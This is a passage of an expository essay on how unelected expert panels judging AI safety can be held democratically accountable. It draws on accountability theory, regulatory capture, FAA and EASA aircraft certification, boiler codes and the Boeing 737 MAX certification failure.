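# Democratic accountability of expert panels on AI safety: lessons from aviation and engineering certification

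## How an unelected expert panel can answer to the public

Governments and AI companies are setting up panels, auditors and standards bodies to judge whether AI systems are safe. Voters do not choose the members of these bodies and cannot vote them out, but they do elect the politicians who create, appoint and fund these bodies, review their work and dismiss their members. The experts therefore answer to the public through elected politicians, which is called indirect accountability. Older fields of engineering have long relied on it. Aviation authorities, for example, decide whether a new type of aircraft may carry passengers, and their successes and failures are relevant to what governments could ask of AI panels.

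A company might want to release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, when tests suggest that the model can help a competent hacker find weaknesses in other people's software and that the company's safeguards block most such requests but not all. Whether the model is safe enough depends partly on technical questions, such as how often the safeguards fail and how much the model adds to what the hacker could already do. It also depends on the acceptable risk level, the probability or severity of harm below which the law allows a product to be released. Someone has to choose that level, and measurement cannot settle the choice.

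Where no law requires outside approval, the company decides for itself, and others can only react afterward, customers by suing and legislators by passing a new law. A legislature can instead give the decision to a minister, an agency or a panel of experts, and who can overrule it then depends on who makes it. Courts can strike down an agency's decision that breaches its statute, and ministers can sometimes override one. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) describes how the German economics minister overruled the Federal Cartel Office, which had decided against a merger between the carmaker Daimler-Benz and the aerospace firm MBB. Parliament can also rewrite the law under which all of them act.

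### Advising, certifying, investigating

How much an expert body must answer for depends on its powers. A technical advisory body, or panel, is a group of experts appointed to judge technical safety questions, whose findings others must consider or act on. For the new model, it might report that the safeguards fail about once in two hundred attempts and leave a minister or agency to decide what to do. A certifier has more power, because the company may not sell or use the model without its approval.

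Investigators work out what happened after something has gone wrong, but often they can only recommend changes. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens makes this point in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) about ombudsmen and audit offices, which can expose mismanagement but usually cannot enforce a remedy. Parliament has to press the minister, who then presses the agency heads.

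A panel's formal role can differ from its actual one. If a minister has never rejected the panel's advice, the panel in effect certifies models, though the law still holds the minister responsible. A certifier that also investigates accidents will eventually have to judge its own approvals.

### The chain of delegation

A chain of delegation connects voters to the panel. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, described parliamentary government as such a chain, and Bovens traces its links. Voters hand their authority to members of parliament, parliament hands most of it to ministers, and ministers hand much of theirs to civil servants or to more or less independent bodies. For the new model, the chain might run as follows. Parliament passes a law requiring an agency's approval before anyone can release a frontier model, the minister appoints the head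 of the agency, and the agency asks the panel whether the model meets the standard. The chain extends into the company if the agency lets the developer's own employees make some of the findings, as aviation authorities do with aircraft manufacturers.

Accountability runs in the opposite direction to delegation. The panel answers to the agency, the agency to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters at the next election. The agency, the minister and parliament each delegate to the level below and account to the level above.

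Strøm analysed these handovers with agency theory, which economists use to study what happens when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it. The principal may pick an unsuitable agent (adverse selection), or a suitable agent may slacken or pursue other aims once in the post (moral hazard). Strøm judged that parliamentary systems may be particularly good at selection but are less certain to prevent moral hazard, and that they suffer from ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency. If the same holds further down the chain, and there is no obvious reason why it should not, careful vetting of panel members will not be enough, and somebody will also have to watch what they do after appointment.

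### What holding to account involves

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain what it did and defend it, the forum may question the actor and judge its conduct, and consequences may follow for the actor. The forum can be a minister, a parliamentary committee, a court, an audit office or a professional association.

Suppose the panel finds the model's safeguards adequate, the agency approves the release, and four months later criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. A parliamentary committee summons the panel's chair, and the law requires her to attend. She explains which tests the panel ran and why the results satisfied it. Committee members press her on why nobody tried the method the criminals used. The committee publishes its verdict, and the minister may then decline to reappoint her. This sequence contains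 every element of Bovens's definition.

If any element is missing, the arrangement is no longer accountability. If the panel only posts its report online, that is transparency, which Bovens regards as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because no particular forum has to examine the report. If the agency invites public comments before the decision, that is consultation, which may be valuable but does not involve judging anyone's past conduct. If the minister orders the panel to reach a certain finding, that is control, and no one has explained their conduct.

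Some scholars define accountability as reporting, justifying and debating, while Bovens and others also include consequences. In his view, the possibility of a sanction, whether or not anyone uses it, separates being held to account from the non-committal supply of information. He counts informal consequences too, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Informal consequences matter for expert panels because part-time members may care little about a lost fee but a good deal about their scientific reputation. People who expect awkward questions at a hearing also tend to adjust what they do beforehand.

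The committee in the hospital case would run into what Bovens, borrowing a phrase from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, calls the problem of many hands. The company built the safeguards, the panel assessed them, the agency signed the approval and parliament wrote the standard, so the committee would have to decide whom to blame. It could treat an organisation as a single actor, start with the person at the top, hold every member responsible for the whole, or judge each member by what he or she contributed. Bovens thinks that blaming every member is hard to square with ordinary moral intuitions except in special cases, such as small bodies that decide collectively, which might include a panel of seven experts.

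The panel faces the opposite difficulty, a problem of many eyes. A court will ask whether it kept to its statute, auditors whether it spent its money properly, and fellow scientists whether its tests were sound. A panel can satisfy one of these forums and fail another, so it matters greatly which can impose consequences.

### Where the authority of a panel comes from

A panel can account fully for its actions and still leave people asking why they should accept its decisions. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) treats legitimacy as whatever gives people a moral duty to obey binding decisions that go against their preferences. Scharpf finds two grounds for it in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy (by the people) comes from decisions that originate in what citizens want. Output legitimacy (for the people) comes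 from decisions that serve citizens' common interest by solving problems they cannot solve alone or through markets. The output side also includes safeguards that stop majorities and office holders from abusing their powers.

The political scientist Vivien Schmidt added a third ground, the quality of the process inside government that turns citizens' demands into policy. Earlier theorists had said little about this process. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, named this ground throughput legitimacy. It covers efficiency, accountability, transparency, and openness to the groups with a stake in the decision. An AI panel would get input legitimacy mainly from the elected legislature that wrote its mandate, output legitimacy from a record of sound verdicts, and throughput legitimacy from fair and open procedure.

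Procedure is the source of legitimacy that a panel can do most to improve by its own efforts, so Schmidt's later warning about it matters. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) argues that good results may make up for thin public participation, and that strong participation may legitimate a policy that works badly. But it holds that even the best procedure cannot compensate for bad results or minimal participation, while corrupt or biased procedure can taint everything else. Schmidt's example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured the Commission's real achievements and helped its opponents claim that the European Union was undemocratic.

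Published minutes and open hearings do not by themselves give an AI panel the right to set the acceptable risk level. Judging the panel by its results will also take time. Schmidt observes that the output of bureaucratic bodies is often indeterminate in the short term, and this problem is acute for a safety panel. A year without a disaster may reflect good judgement or luck, and wrongly blocking a safe model does not show up in accident counts. The criteria of good procedure can also conflict, since greater transparency may make the panel less effective. For example, publishing every detail of how the panel broke a model's safeguards would help hackers as well as inform voters.

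### The case for handing decisions to experts, and the case against

Despite these difficulties, the usual argument for giving the decision to a panel rather than to ministers is expertise. Majone accepts this only in part, pointing out that elected politicians write very detailed tax law and that parliaments and ministries can hire their own experts. Delegation also saves legislators time and spares them the disputes that arise when a bill specifies who pays. A less flattering explanation is that it lets them disguise their responsibility for the results.

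Majone puts most weight on credibility. A democratic government holds office for a limited time, has little reason to pursue policies that pay off after the next election, and cannot bind its successors. His clearest example is public utilities. A company cannot move a waterworks once it is built, so politicians may be tempted to force prices below cost, and investors who foresee this will not build. Majone cites economic historians who use this argument to explain why nearly thirty American states took regulation away from cities and gave it to utility commissions between 1907 and 1922. An independent body makes a promise of adequate prices believable because politicians cannot easily reverse it. The argument applies fairly well to AI. Developers will spend more on safety if they expect the standard to outlast the current minister, and a rule will not deter them if a government can waive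 it for a favoured national company shortly before an election.

Alesina and Tabellini (2003) argue in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* that politicians tend to be preferable for tasks that demand effort more than specific technical ability, and where nobody can tell in advance what the public will want. By these criteria, experts are better suited to measuring how often an AI safeguard fails, because that takes scarce technical skill. But many people have not yet worked out how much risk they will tolerate in exchange for what a new model can do, which favours leaving the risk level to politicians even where experts do the testing.

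The democratic objection is old. John Locke argued that a legislature cannot pass on its power, because the people delegated that power to it. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein, whom Majone quotes, attacked the independence of American regulatory commissions as "the substitution of the voice of the expert for the voice of the people". Majone concedes that elected politicians can transfer their powers to an agency but not their own legitimacy, and that this loss may be the greatest drawback of delegating.

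Majone replies that agencies can be independent of daily political direction and still answer to the public. Politicians create them, define their objectives and procedures, choose their leaders and control their budgets. Agencies must give reasons and hold hearings, and courts can check whether they kept to the statute. Majone acknowledges that this describes the United States better than Europe. British regulators of the 1990s formally answered to Parliament but had little organised supervision, and he cites a critic who thought that English law actively encouraged them to withhold their reasons.

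Majone observed that European agencies had less independence than American ones and also less public accountability. They had little of either because ministers could interfere informally and nobody had to explain the outcome. This comparison is not proof, but it suggests that a legislature designing an AI panel does not have to choose between independence and accountability.

### Capture

When voters no longer control a decision, someone else may gain control of it. A public body is captured when its decisions shift steadily away from its mandate and towards the interest or doctrine of one group. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in a 1971 article that described the power of the state as a "potential resource or threat to every industry". *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* places these words at the origin of the theory. Stigler argued that industries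 often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors.

Later scholars found Stigler's account of regulatory capture too sweeping. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, who edited the collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that most people who allege capture never establish a causal claim. They add that the old picture of powerful firms inevitably buying their regulators has become harder to reconcile with the facts, partly because health, safety and environmental rules have made single-industry regulators far less common. An AI safety panel would oversee a single industry, so Stigler's worry may fit it better than it fits most modern regulators.

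Their own definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, is stricter. Regulation must consistently or repeatedly shift from the public interest towards the industry's interest, and the industry's own intent and action must cause the shift. The public interest is hard to define, and Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes that legislators have passed and courts have upheld. He also places capture on a spectrum from weak to strong.

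If the AI panel clears nineteen of the twenty models that one large developer submits, that rate alone does not prove the developer has captured the panel, since the models may have been safe. A critic would have to show that the panel repeatedly cleared models that fell short of the statutory standard, and that it did so because the developer worked to get that result, not because the panel was understaffed or mistaken. Critics rarely show this. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, for example, a columnist inferred from "regulation failed" that BP, the oil company involved, had captured the regulator. Carpenter and Moss allow that such charges may be quite plausible, but a disaster alone cannot establish them.

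Hempling's *Regulatory Capture* (2014) treats capture as a condition of the regulator. It classifies bribes, threats to deny reappointment and promises of later jobs as corruption, not capture, and says a captured regulator is not a robot carrying out an interest group's commands. Corruption and control are both things the regulated company does. An investigator who follows Carpenter and Moss will look for what the company did, while one who follows Hempling will look at how the regulator thinks.

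Companies are usually the ones suspected of capturing a panel, but two other groups can do so too. One is the government of the day. Ministers are a legitimate link in the chain of delegation, so an open and lawful override, like the German minister's in the Daimler-Benz case, is not capture, even if it is unwise. Pressing a panel in private to depart from its mandate is. Majone reports that the first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed him to be lenient with a textile firm near the minister's constituency.

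A school of thought can also capture a panel. Experts who share a training and a set of assumptions may lean the same way even if nobody pays or pressures them. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* includes chapters on "cultural capture" in the financial crisis and on the capture of economists. On an AI panel, nearly every member might already believe that advanced AI threatens human survival, or nearly every member might find the idea absurd. This kind of capture is the hardest to prove because proving capture requires showing intent, and the members may be sincere and nobody may have set out to influence them.

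## How aircraft and boilers are certified, and who answers for each step

For about a century, civil aviation has relied on unelected experts. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, certifies aircraft. Before an airline can carry passengers on a new type of aircraft, the FAA must issue a type certificate for the design and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. A manufacturer that wants to build the type in quantity also obtains a production certificate for its factory. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases and lists what the company and the agency do in each. A new airliner takes years to complete them.

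### From application to type certificate

The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the aircraft and applies for the type and production certificates. The FAA assigns a project manager, works out how many staff it needs and makes a first assessment of the risks.

FAA staff then set the certification basis, the list of rules that the aircraft must meet. Most of these rules already exist, because *General requirements*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the head of the FAA to set minimum standards for the design, materials, construction and performance of aircraft. For airliners, they include the target that a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. But a new design often has a feature that the rule writers did not anticipate. The FAA then writes special conditions for that feature, grants an exemption, or accepts an alternative as equally safe. The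 company can propose and argue for the alternative, but the FAA decides.

In 2007 the FAA published special conditions for the large lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, requiring the battery design to rule out any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature. The FAA usually invites public comments on special conditions, so outsiders get a chance to object.

Next the company drafts certification plans that specify the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use to prove that it meets each rule, and FAA staff decide whether the proposed methods are technically sound.

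Many of these methods come from committees outside government. Engineers from manufacturers, suppliers, airlines and regulators meet under private bodies such as RTCA and SAE International to write technical standards, and the FAA then announces that following a given standard is an acceptable way to comply. For example, under DO-178C, RTCA's standard for airborne software, the developer classifies each piece of software by what would happen if it failed. Software must meet 71 objectives if its failure could be catastrophic, and 26 if the effects would be only minor. At the strictest level, tests must show that each condition in a decision in the code can by itself change the decision's outcome. Meeting these objectives doesn't measure how often the software will fail. The committee judged that a disciplined process makes failure unlikely enough, and the FAA adopts that judgement when it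 accepts the standard.

The committee cannot bind the FAA. Under *Federal Aviation Administration*, a section of the U.S. Code, a committee's recommendations cannot bind the Secretary of Transportation or the Administrator unless Congress has explicitly directed that committee to review their decisions. A company may also propose a different method and try to persuade the FAA that it works. The FAA is therefore legally accountable for the standard, although its staff will rarely second-guess a document that specialists spent years negotiating.

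An agency can also have authority over a product without a settled way to test it. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) found in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* that the FAA's existing powers generally cover AI in aircraft and air traffic control, but that its procedures for software assurance and testing need updating.

The company supplies most of the evidence, including engineering data and safety assessments, and runs extensive ground and flight tests. FAA inspectors check that the prototype matches the drawings, because testing an aircraft that differs from its drawings proves little about the design. The FAA then authorises and oversees the official flight tests. When a test turns up an anomaly, the company has to correct it, and the FAA judges whether the correction is good enough.

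A final board verifies that the company has satisfied every requirement, and the FAA issues the type certificate. Under the U.S. Code the Administrator's decision is "administratively final", so the Secretary of Transportation cannot reverse it. Someone with legal standing can challenge the decision in a federal appeals court, where judges will review whether the agency followed the law and had evidence for its findings but will not redo the engineering.

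### After the type certificate

The type certificate does not establish that the company can make the five-hundredth aircraft as well as it made the prototype. FAA staff therefore audit the factory's quality system and its supervision of suppliers before a separate board issues the production certificate.

An aircraft's approval can be revised as experience accumulates. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft already in service, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect the aircraft, repair it or operate it differently. ARSA (2025), a trade association for repair stations, compiled a list from the FAA's final rules that shows how routine these orders are. On one day in October 2025, the FAA published a directive requiring electrical tests and new bonding plates on certain Airbus Canada aircraft, effective in five weeks, and another requiring changes to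 the flight manual of certain Airbus aircraft, effective in fifteen days.

Some directives ground aircraft altogether. The FAA certified the 787 in 2011. In January 2013 a battery caught fire on an aircraft parked in Boston, and nine days later another overheated in flight over Japan. The FAA grounded US-registered 787s with an emergency directive, and let them fly again in April after Boeing redesigned the battery and put it in a stronger enclosure.

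### Company engineers who act for the FAA

FAA staff make only some of the findings behind a type certificate. Under delegated certification, a regulator authorises a manufacturer's employees to make approval findings on the regulator's behalf. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2015) reported that one aircraft manufacturer approved about 90 per cent of the design decisions for all of its own aircraft.

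The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) traces the federal government's use of private persons to examine and test aircraft back to at least 1927. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor began to appoint individual designees, including engineers who could approve technical data within their specialty. In the 1950s, as the industry grew rapidly, the government first gave such authority to whole organisations, initially for small aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Separate schemes for repair stations and airlines followed. The 2005 rule merged the organisational schemes into one, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

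The FAA appoints and supervises each individual designee. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), it approves a unit inside the company and the unit's written procedures, then supervises the unit as a system. This takes fewer FAA staff, and NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) reports that the FAA's current ODA order gives this efficiency as a reason to move from individual designees to organisations.

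The most obvious reason the FAA delegates certification work is its volume. The Inspector General counted more than 200,000 aircraft, 1,600 approved manufacturers and 5,400 aircraft operators. The 2005 rule cites an earlier congressional audit that found a fivefold increase in the FAA's certification work over fifty years. Another reason is expertise, since the engineers who know a new wing best usually work for the company that designed it. Delegating routine findings was also meant to free FAA staff for the most safety-critical ones. The FAA added that the organisations' approvals matched its own in quality, although it was assessing a programme it ran itself.

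The proposal for ODA drew comments from 36 people and organisations. Eleven generally supported it and fourteen opposed it, including two unions that represent FAA staff. Opponents pointed to past problems with designees, and more than one commenter thought the FAA should hire inspectors instead. GE Aircraft Engines, a member of the advisory committee that had recommended the new scheme, was pleased that the FAA had kept the spirit of the recommendations. Companies that stood to receive the authority had therefore helped to design it. This industry influence makes the safeguards important, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because it does not show that the FAA departed from its mandate.

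The main safeguard is that members of the unit, while doing delegated work, are "representatives of the Administrator" and legally distinct from their employer. The company pays them, but they answer to the FAA, according to the law firm Adams and Reese's overview, *Organization Designation Authorization*. The company must give them enough authority to do the work and must protect them from conflicting duties and other interference, according to *Organization Designation Authorization* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA may inspect the unit at any time and may end the arrangement for any reason. According to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), senior managers also sign a memorandum promising that the unit will act in the public interest in aviation safety, and unit members take training on interference and must report any that they meet.

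The Administrator can overrule a company engineer who acts as a designee. Under *Issuance of certificates*, the U.S. Code section that permits delegation, anyone affected by a designee's action may ask the Administrator to reconsider it. The Administrator may also reconsider an action without being asked, and must change or reverse it if it proves unreasonable or unwarranted.

Congress tightened the scheme in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve or reject each person an aircraft designer selects for its unit, normally within 30 days, under the U.S. Code section *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*. The FAA can withdraw an approval for any reason it considers appropriate, and the courts cannot review the withdrawal. A U.S. Code section on oversight also requires the FAA to assign its own safety specialists to advise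 the units' members and to audit each unit at least once every seven years. The FAA may not delegate findings of compliance for a feature whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous until it has checked the design's assumptions about human behaviour, unless the task is routine.

In the terms Strøm used for parliamentary government, approving each member guards against adverse selection, while advisers and audits guard against moral hazard. Moral hazard is probably harder to control, because members depend on the company for pay and promotion long after the FAA has vetted them. Controlling it depends heavily on FAA surveillance, which has just changed. A new order took full effect on 30 March 2026, when the FAA cancelled its *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures, Including Change 3* (2013). The new order replaces regular audits with risk-based surveillance, according to the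 FAA's *Questions and Answers* (2025). FAA teams now set a surveillance window of one to four years for each company. For each delegated function, the FAA estimates the likelihood of trouble largely from how many corrective actions the company has yet to complete.

This could put staff where the problems are, but it could also fail unnoticed, because a unit that the FAA has hardly examined will have few problems on file and so look safe. Outsiders will find this hard to check because the weights are in an internal document that the FAA can change without revising the published order.

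### From Congress to the company unit

In American aircraft certification, authority passes from Congress to the Secretary of Transportation, then to the FAA Administrator, the certification staff and finally a unit within the company. Congress writes the aviation statutes and authorises $13.35 billion for FAA operations in fiscal year 2026. The President appoints the Secretary and the Administrator with the Senate's consent. The Administrator must have experience in management and in a field related to aviation, and may not hold a financial interest in an aviation business.

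The Administrator needs the Secretary's advance approval for any regulation that would cost state and local governments or the private sector $250 million or more in a year, or that is significant in other ways. This requirement is in the same U.S. Code section that makes certification decisions final. If the Secretary does not respond within 30 days, the regulation counts as approved. In an emergency the Administrator can issue the regulation first, but must rescind it immediately if the Secretary objects in writing within five working days. The Secretary has no such veto over a type certificate and so cannot pass or fail a particular aircraft, whereas the German economics minister in effect decided an individual case, the Daimler-Benz merger.

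The Administrator serves a five-year term, which can outlast the President who made the appointment, but the law lists no grounds that a President must show to end it early. A fixed term protects an official more clearly when the law also limits the reasons for dismissal (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Michael Whitaker became Administrator in October 2023 and left on 20 January 2025, the day the presidency changed hands.

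Each level of this chain reports to the one above it. The company unit keeps records of its findings and must let the FAA inspect them at any time. Within the FAA, an office that Congress required in 2018 oversees all the ODA units, and since 2021 it has reported directly to the Associate Administrator for Aviation Safety. The Administrator must brief one House committee and one Senate committee twice a year, through September 2028, on the approval of unit members. The briefings must cover whether the FAA met its 30-day deadline, why it rejected anyone and what staffing problems it had. These topics would show whether the FAA was too slow or too strict, but they don't cover the quality of the findings that approved members went on to make. Committee members who want to know about that must ask.

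### The investigator who cannot give orders

The FAA had approved the 787's batteries, but a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigated why they failed. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. In its 2014 report on a 787 battery fire in Boston, it faulted Boeing for a design that did not contain the effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell, and the FAA for missing the flaw during certification.

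The President nominates the NTSB's five members and the Senate confirms them. The U.S. Code allows no more than three members from one party and requires at least three to have technical or professional qualifications in fields such as safety engineering. The NTSB cannot ground an aircraft or amend an FAA rule. Its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* states, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment."

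The recommendations carry weight because the recipient has a duty to respond, meaning it must follow the advice or publish reasons for not doing so. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to tell the NTSB in writing whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The reply must include a timetable for full adoption, or detailed reasons for partial adoption or refusal. The NTSB posts the recommendation and the reply in a free public database. For recommendations about airline operations, the Secretary must also send Congress an annual report that lists refusals with their reasons and explains missed deadlines.

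An agency can still refuse a safety recommendation for years. The NTSB long urged the FAA to require equipment called ADS-B In, which lets a crew see the positions that other aircraft broadcast. The FAA used to consider it unnecessary, according to FlightGlobal's *Firing of NTSB member Todd Inman comes amid battle in Washington*. In January 2025 an airliner collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA then said it supported the technology, and by March 2026 Congress was considering two competing bills on it. The recommendation had no force until elected politicians took it up, and they did so only after a disaster. But the NTSB had already put its case on record, so legislators could draw on it.

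Congress tried to protect the NTSB from political pressure by allowing the President to remove members only for cause, meaning inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown in May 2025 and Todd Inman in March 2026. The White House accused Inman of drinking on the job and harassing staff, which he denied (Los Angeles Times, *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct*, 2026). Brown sued over his removal and lost (Hoff, *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal*, 2026).

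The judge's reasoning applies well beyond Brown. She accepted that the President had violated the statutory limit, according to the conservative news site RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026). But the Supreme Court had ruled in June 2026 that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal in this way, and she held that the same reasoning applied to NTSB members because they also exercise executive power. Unless a higher court disagrees, a President can now dismiss an accident investigator for an unwelcome finding. The duty to respond to NTSB recommendations remains, but the board's members have less protection than Congress intended.

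### Europe's agency and its Board of Appeal

The European Union divides the work among more institutions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues type certificates for aircraft designs. It also drafts the binding safety rules, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopts. EASA publishes detailed specifications and acceptable means of compliance on its own authority, but these do not bind applicants as the Commission's rules do. National authorities issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft and approve most factories.

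EASA's executive director answers to a management board of representatives from the member states and the Commission. Under the EU's 2018 aviation safety regulation, the board chooses the director for a five-year term from a list drawn up by the Commission, and can dismiss the director only if the Commission proposes it. The director may not take instructions from any government. The director is therefore accountable to voters only indirectly, through national governments and through the European Parliament, which can question the director and shares control of the EU budget. After a bad approval, a US congressional committee could summon one person, the FAA Administrator, whereas in Europe responsibility would be spread among the director, the board and the Commission. Bovens described this as the problem of many hands.

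European certification also relies on company engineers, but they do not become representatives of the regulator, EASA. A manufacturer such as Airbus holds a design organisation approval in its own name. Its engineers independently check one another's work, the company declares that the design complies, and EASA decides which findings to verify itself. The European system makes it clearer that the engineers work for the manufacturer, but the American system gives the regulator more direct power over each engineer.

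Applicants can challenge EASA's certification decisions before its Board of Appeal, which has a chair and two other members. EASA's management board appoints them from candidates listed by the Commission, and they may not hold any other post in EASA. A company whose application EASA refuses has two months to appeal. The director can correct the decision at once if the company is plainly right. Otherwise the Board of Appeal rules on the case, and it can either make the decision itself or send the case back with a ruling that EASA must follow. A company that loses can go on to the EU's courts. In the United States, a manufacturer dissatisfied with a decision on an aircraft design argues its case within the FAA and then goes to court, with no close equivalent to the Board of Appeal.

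The Board of Appeal, however, mostly corrects decisions that were too strict. An appellant must be the addressee of the decision or show that it concerns them directly and individually. A manufacturer that EASA has turned down easily meets this test, but a passenger who believes that EASA has approved a dangerous aircraft almost never will. Accident investigators are the main check on lenient approvals. EU law requires each member state to have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulators. EASA, like the US Transportation Secretary, must answer a safety recommendation within 90 days and give reasons if it takes no action.

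### Boilers: a private code, state law and insurers' inspectors

Steam boilers and pressure vessels are much simpler than aircraft, and American states regulate them without a counterpart to the FAA. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state soon enacted a boiler code. Other states wrote different codes, which made things difficult for manufacturers who sold across state lines. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional society, published a common code in 1915 and has revised it ever since. Volunteers from manufacturers, boiler users, insurers and government sit on its committees, and its rules prevent any one interest from holding a majority.

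The code becomes law only when a state or city adopts it, as most states have done. Elected legislators, or officials acting under their statutes, can amend the code, leave out parts of it or decline a new edition. Some jurisdictions adopt a particular edition, so a revision by ASME takes effect there only if someone adopts it. Others adopt whatever edition is current, which keeps the law up to date but lets a private committee change it without review by any elected body. Locke objected to delegating legislative power for this reason.

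A manufacturer that wants to put ASME's mark on a boiler must hold ASME's authorisation and have a contract with an inspection agency, often an insurance company. The agency's inspector must hold a commission from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, whose members are the chief boiler inspectors of the states and Canadian provinces. The inspector checks the design documents and materials, watches the pressure test and signs the data report before the boiler leaves the factory. Once the boiler is in use, state law usually requires periodic inspections. A state employee or an insurer's inspector with a state commission may carry them out, and the state then issues the certificate to operate.

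Insurers lose money when boilers they cover explode, so they have a reason to want strict inspections. Members of an ODA unit at an aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, work for an employer that wants the approval. The boiler system keeps the manufacturer, the author of the code, the inspector and the lawmaker in separate organisations, and it depends on the inspector's employer sharing the cost of a mistake. In American aviation, the FAA writes the rules, applies them and supervises the company's engineers, so the system depends on legal separation inside the company and an investigator outside the FAA. Insurers' incentives are also imperfect, because an insurer may fear losing a customer by being too strict, and the agency that inspects a boiler in the factory may not be the one that insures it later.

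ASME, which writes the boiler code, can also have interests of its own, or members who do. In 1971 a company called Hydrolevel was winning customers with a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. The vice-chairman of the relevant ASME subcommittee worked for Hydrolevel's main competitor, and its chairman was an executive of an insurer, Hartford Steam Boiler. They helped to arrange an enquiry to ASME about such devices and a reply, in ASME's name, that cast doubt on Hydrolevel's product. The competitor's salespeople then showed the reply to customers. Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable, even though the society had gained nothing. The Court reasoned that a society with such an influential code must answer for what its volunteers do in its name, and that the threat of damages would give it a reason to supervise them. The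 remedy came from a private lawsuit, in which no voter or legislator had a part.

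## The Boeing 737 MAX failure and the reviews that followed

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes. At least five official bodies then examined how the FAA had approved the aircraft. They agreed on most of the facts, but one called the FAA's process effective and another saw "regulatory capture".

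### How the flight-control software passed

The MAX was an update of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. In January 2012 Boeing applied for an amended type certificate, which requires a manufacturer to prove compliance mainly for what it has changed. Boeing was hurrying to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It also wanted airlines' 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a contract that obliged Boeing to cut the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 and held options on 191 more.

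The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one.

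In the first design, MCAS worked only in steep turns at high speed. It also needed a second trigger, from an acceleration sensor, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In its safety assessment, Boeing treated a false activation as manageable because the pilots would notice and correct it. Federal guidance assumes that they respond within four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", the certification term for the most severe class of failure. Boeing's formal assessment put a false activation in normal flight two classes lower, as "major", which allows a system to depend on a single sensor.

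The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the ten-second test, and Boeing replied that no rule required it to. At least four Boeing engineers with delegated FAA authority knew of the result and did not report it.

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim. According to the minutes of their meeting, if they presented it as new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". One of the delegates agreed. In December 2015 a delegate asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

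Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let it also act at low speed, because the aircraft was not meeting the FAA's requirements for behaviour near a stall. Boeing dropped the acceleration trigger and raised the limit on each movement to 2.5 degrees, about half the stabiliser's remaining travel. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, later told committee staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the ten-second test existed.

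Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Committee staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. After a test flight that June, a delegate raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and false sensor readings. Boeing's test pilots discounted them, and the delegate did not tell the FAA.

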